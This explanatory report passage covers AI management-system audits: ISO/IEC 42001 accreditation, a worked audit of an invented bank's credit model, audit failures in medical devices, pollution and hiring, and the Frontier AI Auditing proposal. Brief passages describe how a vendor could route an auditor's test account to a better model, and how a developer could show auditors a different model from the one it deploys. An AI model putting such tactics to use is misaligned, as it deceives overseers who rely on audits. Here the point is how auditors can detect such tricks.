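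Accreditation bodies can be more open about certifiers than certifiers are about their clients. ANAB, the US accreditation board, publishes separate lists of accredited certifiers, applicants, suspensions and withdrawals in its *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory*. A listed withdrawal doesn't prove misconduct, because certifiers can also give up their accreditation voluntarily. Losing accreditation would be a severe penalty for a certifier whose clients need accredited certificates, and the threat probably matters more than the few cases in which an accreditation body carries it out.

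### How many certifiers are accredited

There is no published worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's undated *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reports that 15 certifiers had applied. Announcements show that at least four have since been accredited: DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and BSI (2026). In late September 2026, ANAB's public list of applicants included four more certifiers waiting for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation, one of them since March 2025.

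Adding up national lists would overstate the total. BSI is accredited by the American, British and Dutch bodies, so it would be counted three times.

Accreditation bodies are adopting ISO/IEC 42006 as a common standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for certifiers, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for accreditation. Japan made it a national standard on 20 August 2026, according to JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026). The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), is still a draft and was open for public comment until 10 October.

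## A worked audit: tracing one refused loan

The bank in this section and its customers, records and figures are invented, but the requirements are real. The bank built a statistical model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will fail to repay, and it refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 8%. It used the model to make 200,000 decisions in the third quarter of 2026. The bank holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has hired an outside auditor to carry out its internal audit. Her task is wider than a certification audit because she may also rerun the model.

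In October she draws 59 decisions at random from the letters the bank sent to applicants. One letter went to a self-employed plumber who had asked for €12,000. The bank refused him on 14 August, citing his existing debts and a missed payment.

In addition to a letter, the plumber may be entitled to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads the AI Act as giving people in his position this right from 2 August 2026. The Act's logging duty starts sixteen months later, so until then a bank may have to explain a decision even though the Act doesn't require it to keep the records behind that decision.

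### From the letter to the training data

The auditor works backwards from the letter. BC-4, in the second row, is a control that the bank wrote and added to its Statement of Applicability.

| Record | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | A.6.2.8, event logs | Find the entry by application number and compare it with the letter | Entry 96,204: refusal at 10:42:07, estimated risk 9.4% |
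| Input | BC-4, keep the exact data behind each decision | Compare the stored data with the application form and the credit agency's report | They match |
| Model version | Clause 8.1, control of operations and changes | Calculate the archived file's checksum and compare it with the log | Version 7.2; the checksums match |
| Training data | A.7.5, data provenance | Recalculate the dataset's checksum and look up the source of each file | 14 files, all with a recorded source |
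| Test report | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Check the model's checksum, the date and the pass mark | Passed on 2 June |
| Approval | A.6.2.5, deployment | Check who approved the release, with what authority, and when | Head of credit risk, 5 June; live on 9 June |
| Human override | A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Search for any change or review by staff | No override, but one review |

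The auditor compares this entry with the bank's own logging procedure, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify what a log entry must contain. The procedure requires the time, the model's checksum, the result and the two factors that raised the estimate most. Open Security Architecture pairs control A.6.2.8 with several audit controls in NIST SP 800-53, including AU-2 and AU-3, so a bank that also follows the NIST catalogue can use the same log for both.

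The two reasons in the letter match the two factors in the log. The plumber would have found the letter just as believable if it had given his short time at his address as the reason. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), US law requires the reasons in a refusal letter to relate only to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The rule doesn't bind a European bank, but it makes a good audit criterion.

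The auditor checks the input against a credit report she gets directly from the agency, because two of the bank's own files could contain the same typing error. The report shows debts of €31,000, the same as the stored input.

The model's checksum appears in the log, the archive, the test report and the approval, so she knows they all concern the same file. The test report predates the release, as it should. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation also generally comes before first use, and a bank that cannot wait should consider limits on the model or closer monitoring. The head of credit risk approved the release from her own account. In Teleport's *ISO 42001 Evidence*, an auditor describes looking for approvals that lead back to a specific person or system.

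The last row takes the longest to check. The log shows no override, which could mean that nobody looked at the case again or that somebody did and left no record. The auditor finds a note from 17 August in the customer service system, where an employee wrote that he had spoken to the plumber and that the decision stood. The bank's procedure requires an override record only when an employee changes a result, so the lack of one here conforms. But the log alone can't show how often staff review refusals and agree with them.

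These records are in five systems, linked only by the application number and the checksum. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes earlier work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who split automated decision-making into stages, from commissioning to investigation, and asked which records each stage needs. *Record Sufficiency* proposes a stricter requirement, a single record, made when the decision is issued, that lets a reader understand the decision. The bank could come close to this by copying the input, the reasons and the approval number into each log entry. It would hold more copies of personal data, but the trail would survive the replacement of any one system.

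### Completeness: counting the letters

To find missing entries, an auditor needs to start from a separate record. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, gives the example of looking for sales that a company never recorded. The auditor starts from shipping documents, because a sample of recorded sales would not include the missing ones. For the credit model, the auditor can start from the decision letters.

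Comparing the number of letters with the number of logged decisions can reveal missing log entries only if the letters aren't generated from the log. Otherwise, a decision missing from the log would have no letter either, and the two counts would still match. At this bank, the loan system orders the letters and a printing firm bills for each one, so the numbers ordered and billed don't depend on the log.

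| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Letters sent, July to September | 203,150 |
| Second letters to joint applicants | −2,600 |
| Letters about decisions made in June | −1,100 |
| September decisions with letters sent in October | +550 |
| Decisions, counted from the letters | 200,000 |
| Log entries | 199,700 |
| Duplicate entries, where the software tried twice | −112 |
| Decisions in the log | 199,588 |
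| Decisions missing from the log | 412 |

The auditor matches the two lists by application number. Comparing only the totals would show 300 missing entries, because duplicates offset another 112. She also checks for logged decisions without a letter, which would mean that the bank never told the applicant, and finds none.

All 412 missing decisions date from the afternoon of 9 September, when the main server was down and a standby server ran the model. None of them was in her sample of 59. A sample drawn from the letters had only about an 11% chance of including one, and a sample drawn from the log had no chance. A computer can match 200,000 application numbers in seconds, so there is no reason to sample for this test. She samples only for checks that need a person, such as reading the plumber's credit report.

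### Sampling: 59 records or 299

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If a share p of all decisions has a fault somewhere in its trail, one random pick is sound with probability 1 − p, and n picks are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this probability to be at most 5%, so that she would rarely see a clean sample from a bank with too many faults. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

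n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so she needs 59 records. For 1%, it is 298.1, so she needs 299. At half an hour per record, the first sample takes about four days' work and the second about nineteen. The size of the population hardly affects the number of records needed, as PCAOB notes, so 59 would also be enough for a bank with two million decisions.

The PCAOB gives 5% as a reasonable rate when an auditor wants a high degree of assurance about a financial control, but for this bank 5% would be 10,000 people a quarter. A bank that wants to answer every complaint from its records should probably pay for the 299.

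The plumber's trail is sound, but the bank can't produce the stored input for one of the other 58, a refusal on 22 July. Under the PCAOB's rule, if an auditor can't check an item, she should ordinarily count it as a fault, since otherwise a company could improve its audit results by losing files.

One fault in 59 is 1.7%, or about 3,400 decisions a quarter, and this is her best estimate. The upper limit is much higher. It is the value of p at which a sample of 59 would contain no more than one fault only one time in twenty:

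(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05

The solution is about 7.8%, or 15,600 decisions. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives 7.7% for one fault in 60. The auditor can therefore no longer state, at her chosen confidence level, that fewer than 5% of the trails are faulty.

A sample of 93 with one fault would have supported that statement. But she can't draw another 34 records now and hope they are clean. An auditor who always drew the extra records after finding one fault would pass a bank with a true fault rate of 5% about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. Before she starts, she has to choose either the larger sample or a two-stage plan that allows for the second draw.

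She also learns little about rare cases from a random sample. Bank staff overrode the model 1,200 times in the quarter, and a random sample of 59 decisions has a 70% chance of including none of these overrides. She draws a separate sample of overrides, which matter out of proportion to their number because an employee can use one to favour a friend.

### Integrity: hash chains and Merkle proofs

So far the auditor has assumed that the log still contains what the software wrote. Clause 7.5.3 requires the bank to protect its records adequately, and the bank does this with a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short code of fixed length, like the checksums above, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same code. Each log entry e_i gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

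h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

The symbol || means that the software joins the two pieces end to end before it calculates the hash.

Suppose the plumber complains, and an employee changes the risk in entry 96,204 from 9.4% to 14% to make the refusal look better. The stored hash no longer matches the entry, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. Removing an entry from the middle, inserting one or changing the order also breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a log of this kind with 2,000 random alterations. The check caught all of them, as expected from the formula, and took tens of microseconds per entry.

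A cleverer employee would also recalculate the other 103,496 hashes, which takes a laptop less than a second, and the new chain would have no flaw. Only someone who holds a copy of an earlier hash could detect the change. The bank therefore sends its latest hash and the number of entries to a time-stamping company every evening. The auditor recalculates the chain, compares it with the 92 copies for the quarter and finds that they all agree. This shows that nobody has changed the plumber's entry since the evening of 14 August, although someone could have changed it that afternoon, before the bank sent that day's hash.

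The number of entries matters because cutting off the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a system that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, acknowledges that the system's chain check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, adds regular checkpoints with a time stamp from an outside party. If that party is a qualified provider under EU law, the checkpoints gain a legal presumption of integrity, so whoever disputes them has to show that they are wrong.

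To verify one entry in a hash chain, the auditor needs the whole log, including every other customer's data. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates how a change to any record alters every hash above it, up to the root. To prove that the plumber's entry is in the tree, the bank supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. Two hundred thousand entries need 18 levels, because 17 levels hold only 131,072. The plumber's lawyer could combine the entry with those 18 hashes, 576 bytes in total, and check that the result equals the root the bank had already given to an outsider.

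The saving is far greater for larger logs. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events, where a proof took 3 KB compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. They also describe a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log contains everything in last month's and only adds to it. *RFC 9162*, an internet specification for public logs of website certificates, uses both kinds.

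Without outside copies of the root, a bank could keep two logs, show one to its auditor and the other to its regulator, and give valid proofs for each. Crosby and Wallach say the people who receive roots must compare them to prevent this. An older method, from Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), protects entries made before an attacker takes over the logging machine, but the attacker can write anything in the log after that.

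None of this would have revealed the 412 missing decisions, because the first entry after the outage follows correctly from the last one before it and the chain has no gap. Hashes can't detect false entries either. If the software had recorded debts of €13,000 when the credit report listed €31,000, the chain would have preserved the wrong figure.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that addresses part of the problem. It returns a signed receipt with each decision, stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. If the bank's loan system had sent letters only after getting a receipt that confirmed storage, the bank would have discovered the missing log within minutes. Waiting for storage cut the prototype's speed from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. That is still fast enough for the bank, since 200,000 decisions would take fourteen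 minutes. But Beshane says that whoever holds the signing key can still leave out decisions before the software seals a batch, and that a signature doesn't prove the model ran.

### Rerunning the decision

The auditor can test whether the model ran as recorded in the log. She loads the archived version 7.2, with the software libraries from that time, and gives it the plumber's stored input. The result is 9.4%, which matches the log to four decimal places. She and the bank had agreed beforehand that a difference in the fifth place wouldn't matter.

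She then changes one detail at a time. With debts of €20,000 instead of €31,000, the estimate falls to 7.6%, low enough for the bank to have lent him the money. Without the missed payment, it falls only to 8.7%, which is still too high. Both reasons in the letter therefore affected the estimate.

A successful rerun does not prove that the refusal was right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs hold enough information to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate. If the credit agency had confused the plumber with his father, who has the same name, the rerun would produce the same wrong refusal. The auditor would discover the mix-up only by asking the plumber or the agency.

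### Generative and hosted models

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a language model that reads bank statements and recommends a decision. One rerun would no longer be enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can turn this off with a setting called temperature, but the output may still vary. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this order depends on how many requests the server processes together, so the plumber's result could depend on how busy the server was.

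Engineers can fix this with some loss of speed. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method that gives the same result however many requests are processed at once. *LLM-42* proposes a faster method that applies only to requests that need it, such as those an auditor may later repeat. The bank would have to switch it on when it makes the decision, because using it only for the rerun can't recover an answer produced without it.

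Without such a fix, the auditor has to decide how closely a rerun must match the original. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which more than 98% of the tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces, were identical when researchers repeated a run with fixed settings. But a single token can separate "approve" from "refuse", so for loans she should compare the decisions first and the wording second. If the model refuses the plumber in 60 of 100 reruns and approves him in 40, the bank has a serious problem even if the log is accurate, because chance decided his application.

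In tests on financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave fully consistent answers and that larger ones did so less often. A bank might reasonably accept a somewhat less capable model in exchange for that consistency.

The comparison is harder still with AI agents. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can reach the same decision after consulting different documents. The auditor therefore has to state whether she compared only the final answer or also the steps. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a working system at a financial company, none of the agent frameworks on its own produced a record that a lender could use to give the reasons for a refusal. The engineers had to record the messages between agents as well as the calls to the models.

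Even when every step is on record, it can be hard to tell which one caused the refusal. Mahale gives an example with four steps, in which a document search largely decides the outcome and two other steps have no influence. If the investigator changes a step and reruns the later ones with new random draws, one of the two steps with no influence appears to have exactly the same effect as the search. Replaying the original random draws removes this error, but then the search itself appears to have no effect in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. An agent's log should therefore include the random draws, and an auditor shouldn't rule out a step based on a single replay.

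If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the bank may have no file to archive and no checksum to calculate. The supplier could replace the model without changing its name. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no single organisation controls a language model's whole life cycle, and calls for trails that still work when some of the information is missing. Besides a contractual right to have old versions rerun, the bank can ask for the supplier's signed statement of which version produced each answer. It can also send the same 200 invented applications to the model every morning and keep the answers. A sudden shift in those answers would show that the supplier's system had changed, though a small update might go unnoticed.

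Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should validate and monitor the models they buy even when suppliers withhold code and data. The guidance isn't enforceable, and it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

### Two findings

The auditor reports two nonconformities:

> **Finding 1.** Control A.6.2.8 requires event logging at least while the AI system is in use. Between 14:05 and 15:30 on 9 September 2026, the credit model decided 412 applications on the standby server. The event log has no entry for any of them. The evidence is the application numbers, the letters, and the server's settings for that day, which show that logging was switched off. **Finding 2.** Control BC-4 in the bank's Statement of Applicability requires the bank to keep an unaltered copy of the data behind each decision for five years. The auditor requested these data for 59 decisions. The bank could not produce them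 for one, a refusal on 22 July 2026. The evidence is the request, the bank's written reply, and the log entry for that decision.

Both may well be minor under the rules for certifiers, if the outage was a single event and few inputs are missing. The bank can count the missing inputs with an automated search for all 200,000 files, which would replace the estimate of up to 7.8% with an exact number.

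If the bank reruns the model to fill the gap in the log for the 412 decisions, it should record the results in new entries with the current date and a note that they are reconstructions. Backdated entries would break the hash chain and make a calculation from October look like a record from September.

The second finding depends entirely on what the bank promised. The table shows the same missing input under three different Statements of Applicability.

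| Statement of Applicability | Result for the missing input |
|---|---|
| Lists A.6.2.8 and BC-4 | Nonconformity, because the bank did not apply a control it had adopted |
| Lists A.6.2.8 only; the logging procedure does not include inputs | No nonconformity |
| Lists BC-4 as "in progress": live for online applications, planned for branches by March 2027 | Nonconformity if the refusal came from the website; probably none if it came from a branch |

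The third version is realistic. The *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* from Aona, a software vendor, says that an entry marked "in progress" is not a failure and that auditors prefer a credible plan to a claim that everything is finished. An auditor would still want to see a budget and a person responsible for the March deadline.

As with the retailer's chatbot, the auditor can still object under the second version if the bank's own risk register lists "unable to check a disputed refusal" and names stored inputs as the remedy. Otherwise she has to show that the risk assessment itself is inadequate, which is much harder.

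The bank couldn't avoid the first finding as easily, because few auditors would accept any reason for excluding event logs from a credit model. The compliance software firm SureCloud uses credit decisions as its example of when a control can be critical.

Finding 2 also gives the bank an incentive to delete BC-4, which would avoid the same finding next year, provided that its managers approve the change and the risk assessment supports it. The auditor should therefore compare each new Statement with the previous one and ask about every control the bank has removed. The applicant whom the bank refused on 22 July is no better off under any of the three versions, because nobody can rerun the decision without the input.

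## When third-party audits fail: medical devices, pollution and hiring

Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024, so the best evidence on how third-party audits fail comes from other audit schemes. French and German courts spent years hearing cases about a certifier that missed a breast implant fraud, and economists ran an experiment on pollution auditors in India. New York City's law on hiring software has produced less evidence, but it concerns AI directly.

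### The implants and the missing gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a notified body to assess its quality system, and it chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a different gel from the one in the approved design. Criminal investigators established that it had done so since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

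TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before these visits, PIP switched production to the approved silicone and hid every sign of the industrial kind, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*, 2020). As a result, the factory was following its procedures when the auditors saw it.

PIP also deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it didn't add fake purchases of the approved gel. In 2004 it bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Leftover stock could hardly explain that. An auditor at PIP could have compared gel purchases with implant production, just as the bank's auditor in the worked example compared the log with the letters and found 412 missing log entries.

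TÜV Rheinland argued in court that this comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other silicone products from the same supplier, and an auditor would have had to allow for stocks and cancelled orders. The company also cited the 2006 edition of ISO 17021, the forerunner of today's general rules for certifiers, and said that under such standards auditors work from samples unless they see signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the company's role was to verify procedures, not to test products, and that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

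These points are reasonable for most years but weak for 2004. Auditors didn't need a full reconciliation to notice that the manufacturer bought none of its main ingredient that year. TÜV Rheinland's own auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. They could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

### What the certifier owed to patients

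Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany, later had them removed, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties a notified body had. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that EU law imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may break the rules must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them.

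Under this answer, an auditor who looks at very little may never have a duty to look harder, because it will find very little evidence. The French courts avoided this problem by treating the purchasing records as the evidence. They reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, so the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. The German courts had worked from a different account, in which TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. On that account, a German appeal court had considered announced visits sufficient because nothing had aroused suspicion.

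In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled out claims based on the contract between PIP and its certifier. It held that patients could in principle still claim for breach of a legal duty, and sent the case, in which a health insurer wanted €50,287 for operations on 26 women, back to the appeal court. The ruling seems to have helped nobody in the end. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 dismissals, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had rejected claims too. (The company's account cites a 2017 ruling by the Federal Court in its favour and leaves out the one from 2020.)

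The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reached the opposite conclusion. According to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, or about €40 million in all. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 women for lack of traceability, regardless of what the certifier had done, because their documents did not establish that they had received the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

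In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but quashed the decision on damages. The appeal court had held the company liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The appeal court in Lyon has to decide on damages again. In February 2023, the Aix court had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to the victims' lawyers cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites a further Cour de cassation ruling from January 2024, under which the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections that the facts called for.

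Notified bodies will also assess some AI systems, so these rulings are a fair guide to what courts may expect of them. Certifiers that issue voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have no comparable role in EU law, so a patient harmed by a certified company's model would probably have a weaker claim against the certifier.

### Auditing the factory that exists on other days

An AI company could easily copy PIP's trick. If the X-ray vendor knows which account the auditor will use for testing, it could send that account's images to a slower, more accurate model and everyone else's to the ordinary one. The auditor can guard against this by testing through a hospital's account without notice, or by calculating the checksum of the model file on a hospital's server.

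Purchase records can also help. If the vendor says it trained its model on 300,000 licensed images, the auditor can ask the hospitals that supplied them how many they delivered. If they delivered 180,000, the vendor has to explain the other 120,000. But this check is weaker for data than for silicone, because PIP used up gel with every implant, whereas a vendor can copy the same images into ten models without buying more. Matching totals would not show that a model was trained only on licensed data.

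Both checks need access to something that the client did not prepare for the audit. TÜV Rheinland had legal powers to make unannounced visits and request tests but didn't use them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier depends more on its contract for such access, so it should settle the terms before the audit begins.

TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates only after French inspectors exposed the fraud. Outsiders would struggle to count similar cases in AI, because certifiers don't have to publish which certificates they suspend or withdraw.

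### An experiment with pollution auditors

PIP chose and paid its certifier, as clients of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do. The court rulings do not show how much this mattered. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator let economists change who chose and paid the auditors.

Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. The system has strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

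The safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the system as "largely corrupted". Auditors and people at the plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

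In two industrial regions, the experiment covered all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors of this kind. The economists randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The last column of the table compares both systems with AI certification.

| | Old system | New system | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The client |
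| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covers the measurements | The client, at a price it negotiates |
| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | A technical agency repeats a random 20% of readings without notice | Nobody as a rule, apart from the accreditation body's checks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depends on accuracy in the second year | None |

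Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading could also differ from a repeat measurement taken two weeks later. But honest differences would go in both directions, and under the old system an implausible number of readings were just below the limit.

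Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Average pollution at these plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

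Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped on its own. The economists also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated, like a pollution reading. A second auditor can recalculate a checksum, rerun a test set on the same model, or check whether the inputs for the same 59 loan decisions are there. A judgement about whether a risk assessment is adequate is much harder to repeat, since two honest auditors may disagree, and paying them to agree would encourage them to guess each other's opinions.

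Rechecks would be affordable. The certification audit of the X-ray vendor took 12.8 auditor days. At that length, repeating one audit in five in full would add an average of 2.6 auditor days per client. Repeating only the checks on sampled records would take much less time.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, so plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them. But a company that dislikes its assigned ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can do without the certificate. The pollution reports also went to a regulator with the power to punish, whereas a certifier's findings are confidential. More truthful findings would still affect who gets a certificate, but they might change companies' behaviour less than they did in Gujarat.

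### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, applies to automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The workplace consultancy DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit must be independent and that employers who break the rules face civil penalties.

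Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for published audits at 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, so one that has published nothing may be breaking the law, may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may have decided that its tool does not count. The paper's title refers to this problem, which affects any such search. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites employers' discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also chooses the scope of its certification, but the certificate must at least state that scope.

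The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for finding employers that break the law. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

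The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. An employer that published a poor audit may have run a greater risk than one that published nothing. Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

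The Comptroller reviewed the department, not the bias auditors, so his findings do not show whether the published audits were any good. There is reason to doubt that they were, because the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results for the same tool.

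Even the arithmetic allows this. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The city's guidance includes an example in which a vendor supplies data from several employers, and the auditor seems to merge all of it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that this blurs the differences between jobs. Suppose the tool screens applicants for two jobs:

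| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Office | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool halves women's chances in the warehouse and men's in the office, but the combined figures show no disparity. An auditor could report only the combined figures in the last row and say that the city's own example does the same. An audit standard for hiring tools should therefore require a separate ratio for each job, at least where there are enough applicants to calculate one.

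### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of audit for companies whose AI is at most a year behind the best. Auditors would have access to confidential material, including the inner workings of models, training processes and staff interviews, to check the companies' safety and security claims. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

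Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust the result.

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed now as a minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
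| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

PIP gave its auditors complete but false documents. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out that sort of deception, and nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit. A developer could therefore receive the best audit available today while showing its auditors a different model from the one its customers use, although AAL-2 would make this harder. The levels still improve on an ordinary certificate, because a reader who sees "AAL-1" can find out that the auditors relied largely on what the company told them.

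The proposal is less convincing on payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They say other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored". Gujarat already had limits on how long an auditor could serve one plant, along with recertification and penalties, and 29% of its audits were still false. Central payment and random rechecks are better supported by evidence than any of these safeguards and should come first.

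The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be well suited to do the rechecks. Brundage and colleagues model it on the US audit overseer, the PCAOB, and would let it revoke accreditation. The Comptroller's review in New York shows why this body would also need regular outside scrutiny.

Another weakness is that developers could decline to be audited, except where state law requires it. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will push developers to accept audits. This might work for a company that wants to sell to hospitals or the military, but not for one that sells only to consumers and goes without insurance.

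The proposal deals better with change. An audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. Automated monitoring would check for changes between in-depth reviews, and a new release or a serious incident could prompt another in-depth review.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI, such as Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits. That is no reason to reject the argument, but developers and governments should get their own estimates of what such audits would cost.

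### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

An audit that includes training processes and staff interviews will cost far more than the X-ray vendor's 12.8 days of auditing. The largest developers can afford it. A company of fifty people whose model is within a year of the best may not be able to, but the levels would let it start with AAL-1. Cutting the price much further would make the audits less reliable. In Gujarat, audits were cheap because auditors could skip the measurements.

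Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. They could lose their business if a model were stolen, and a detailed report on weak security would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. They suggest that an AI system could summarise for the auditors any material that is too sensitive even for this arrangement.

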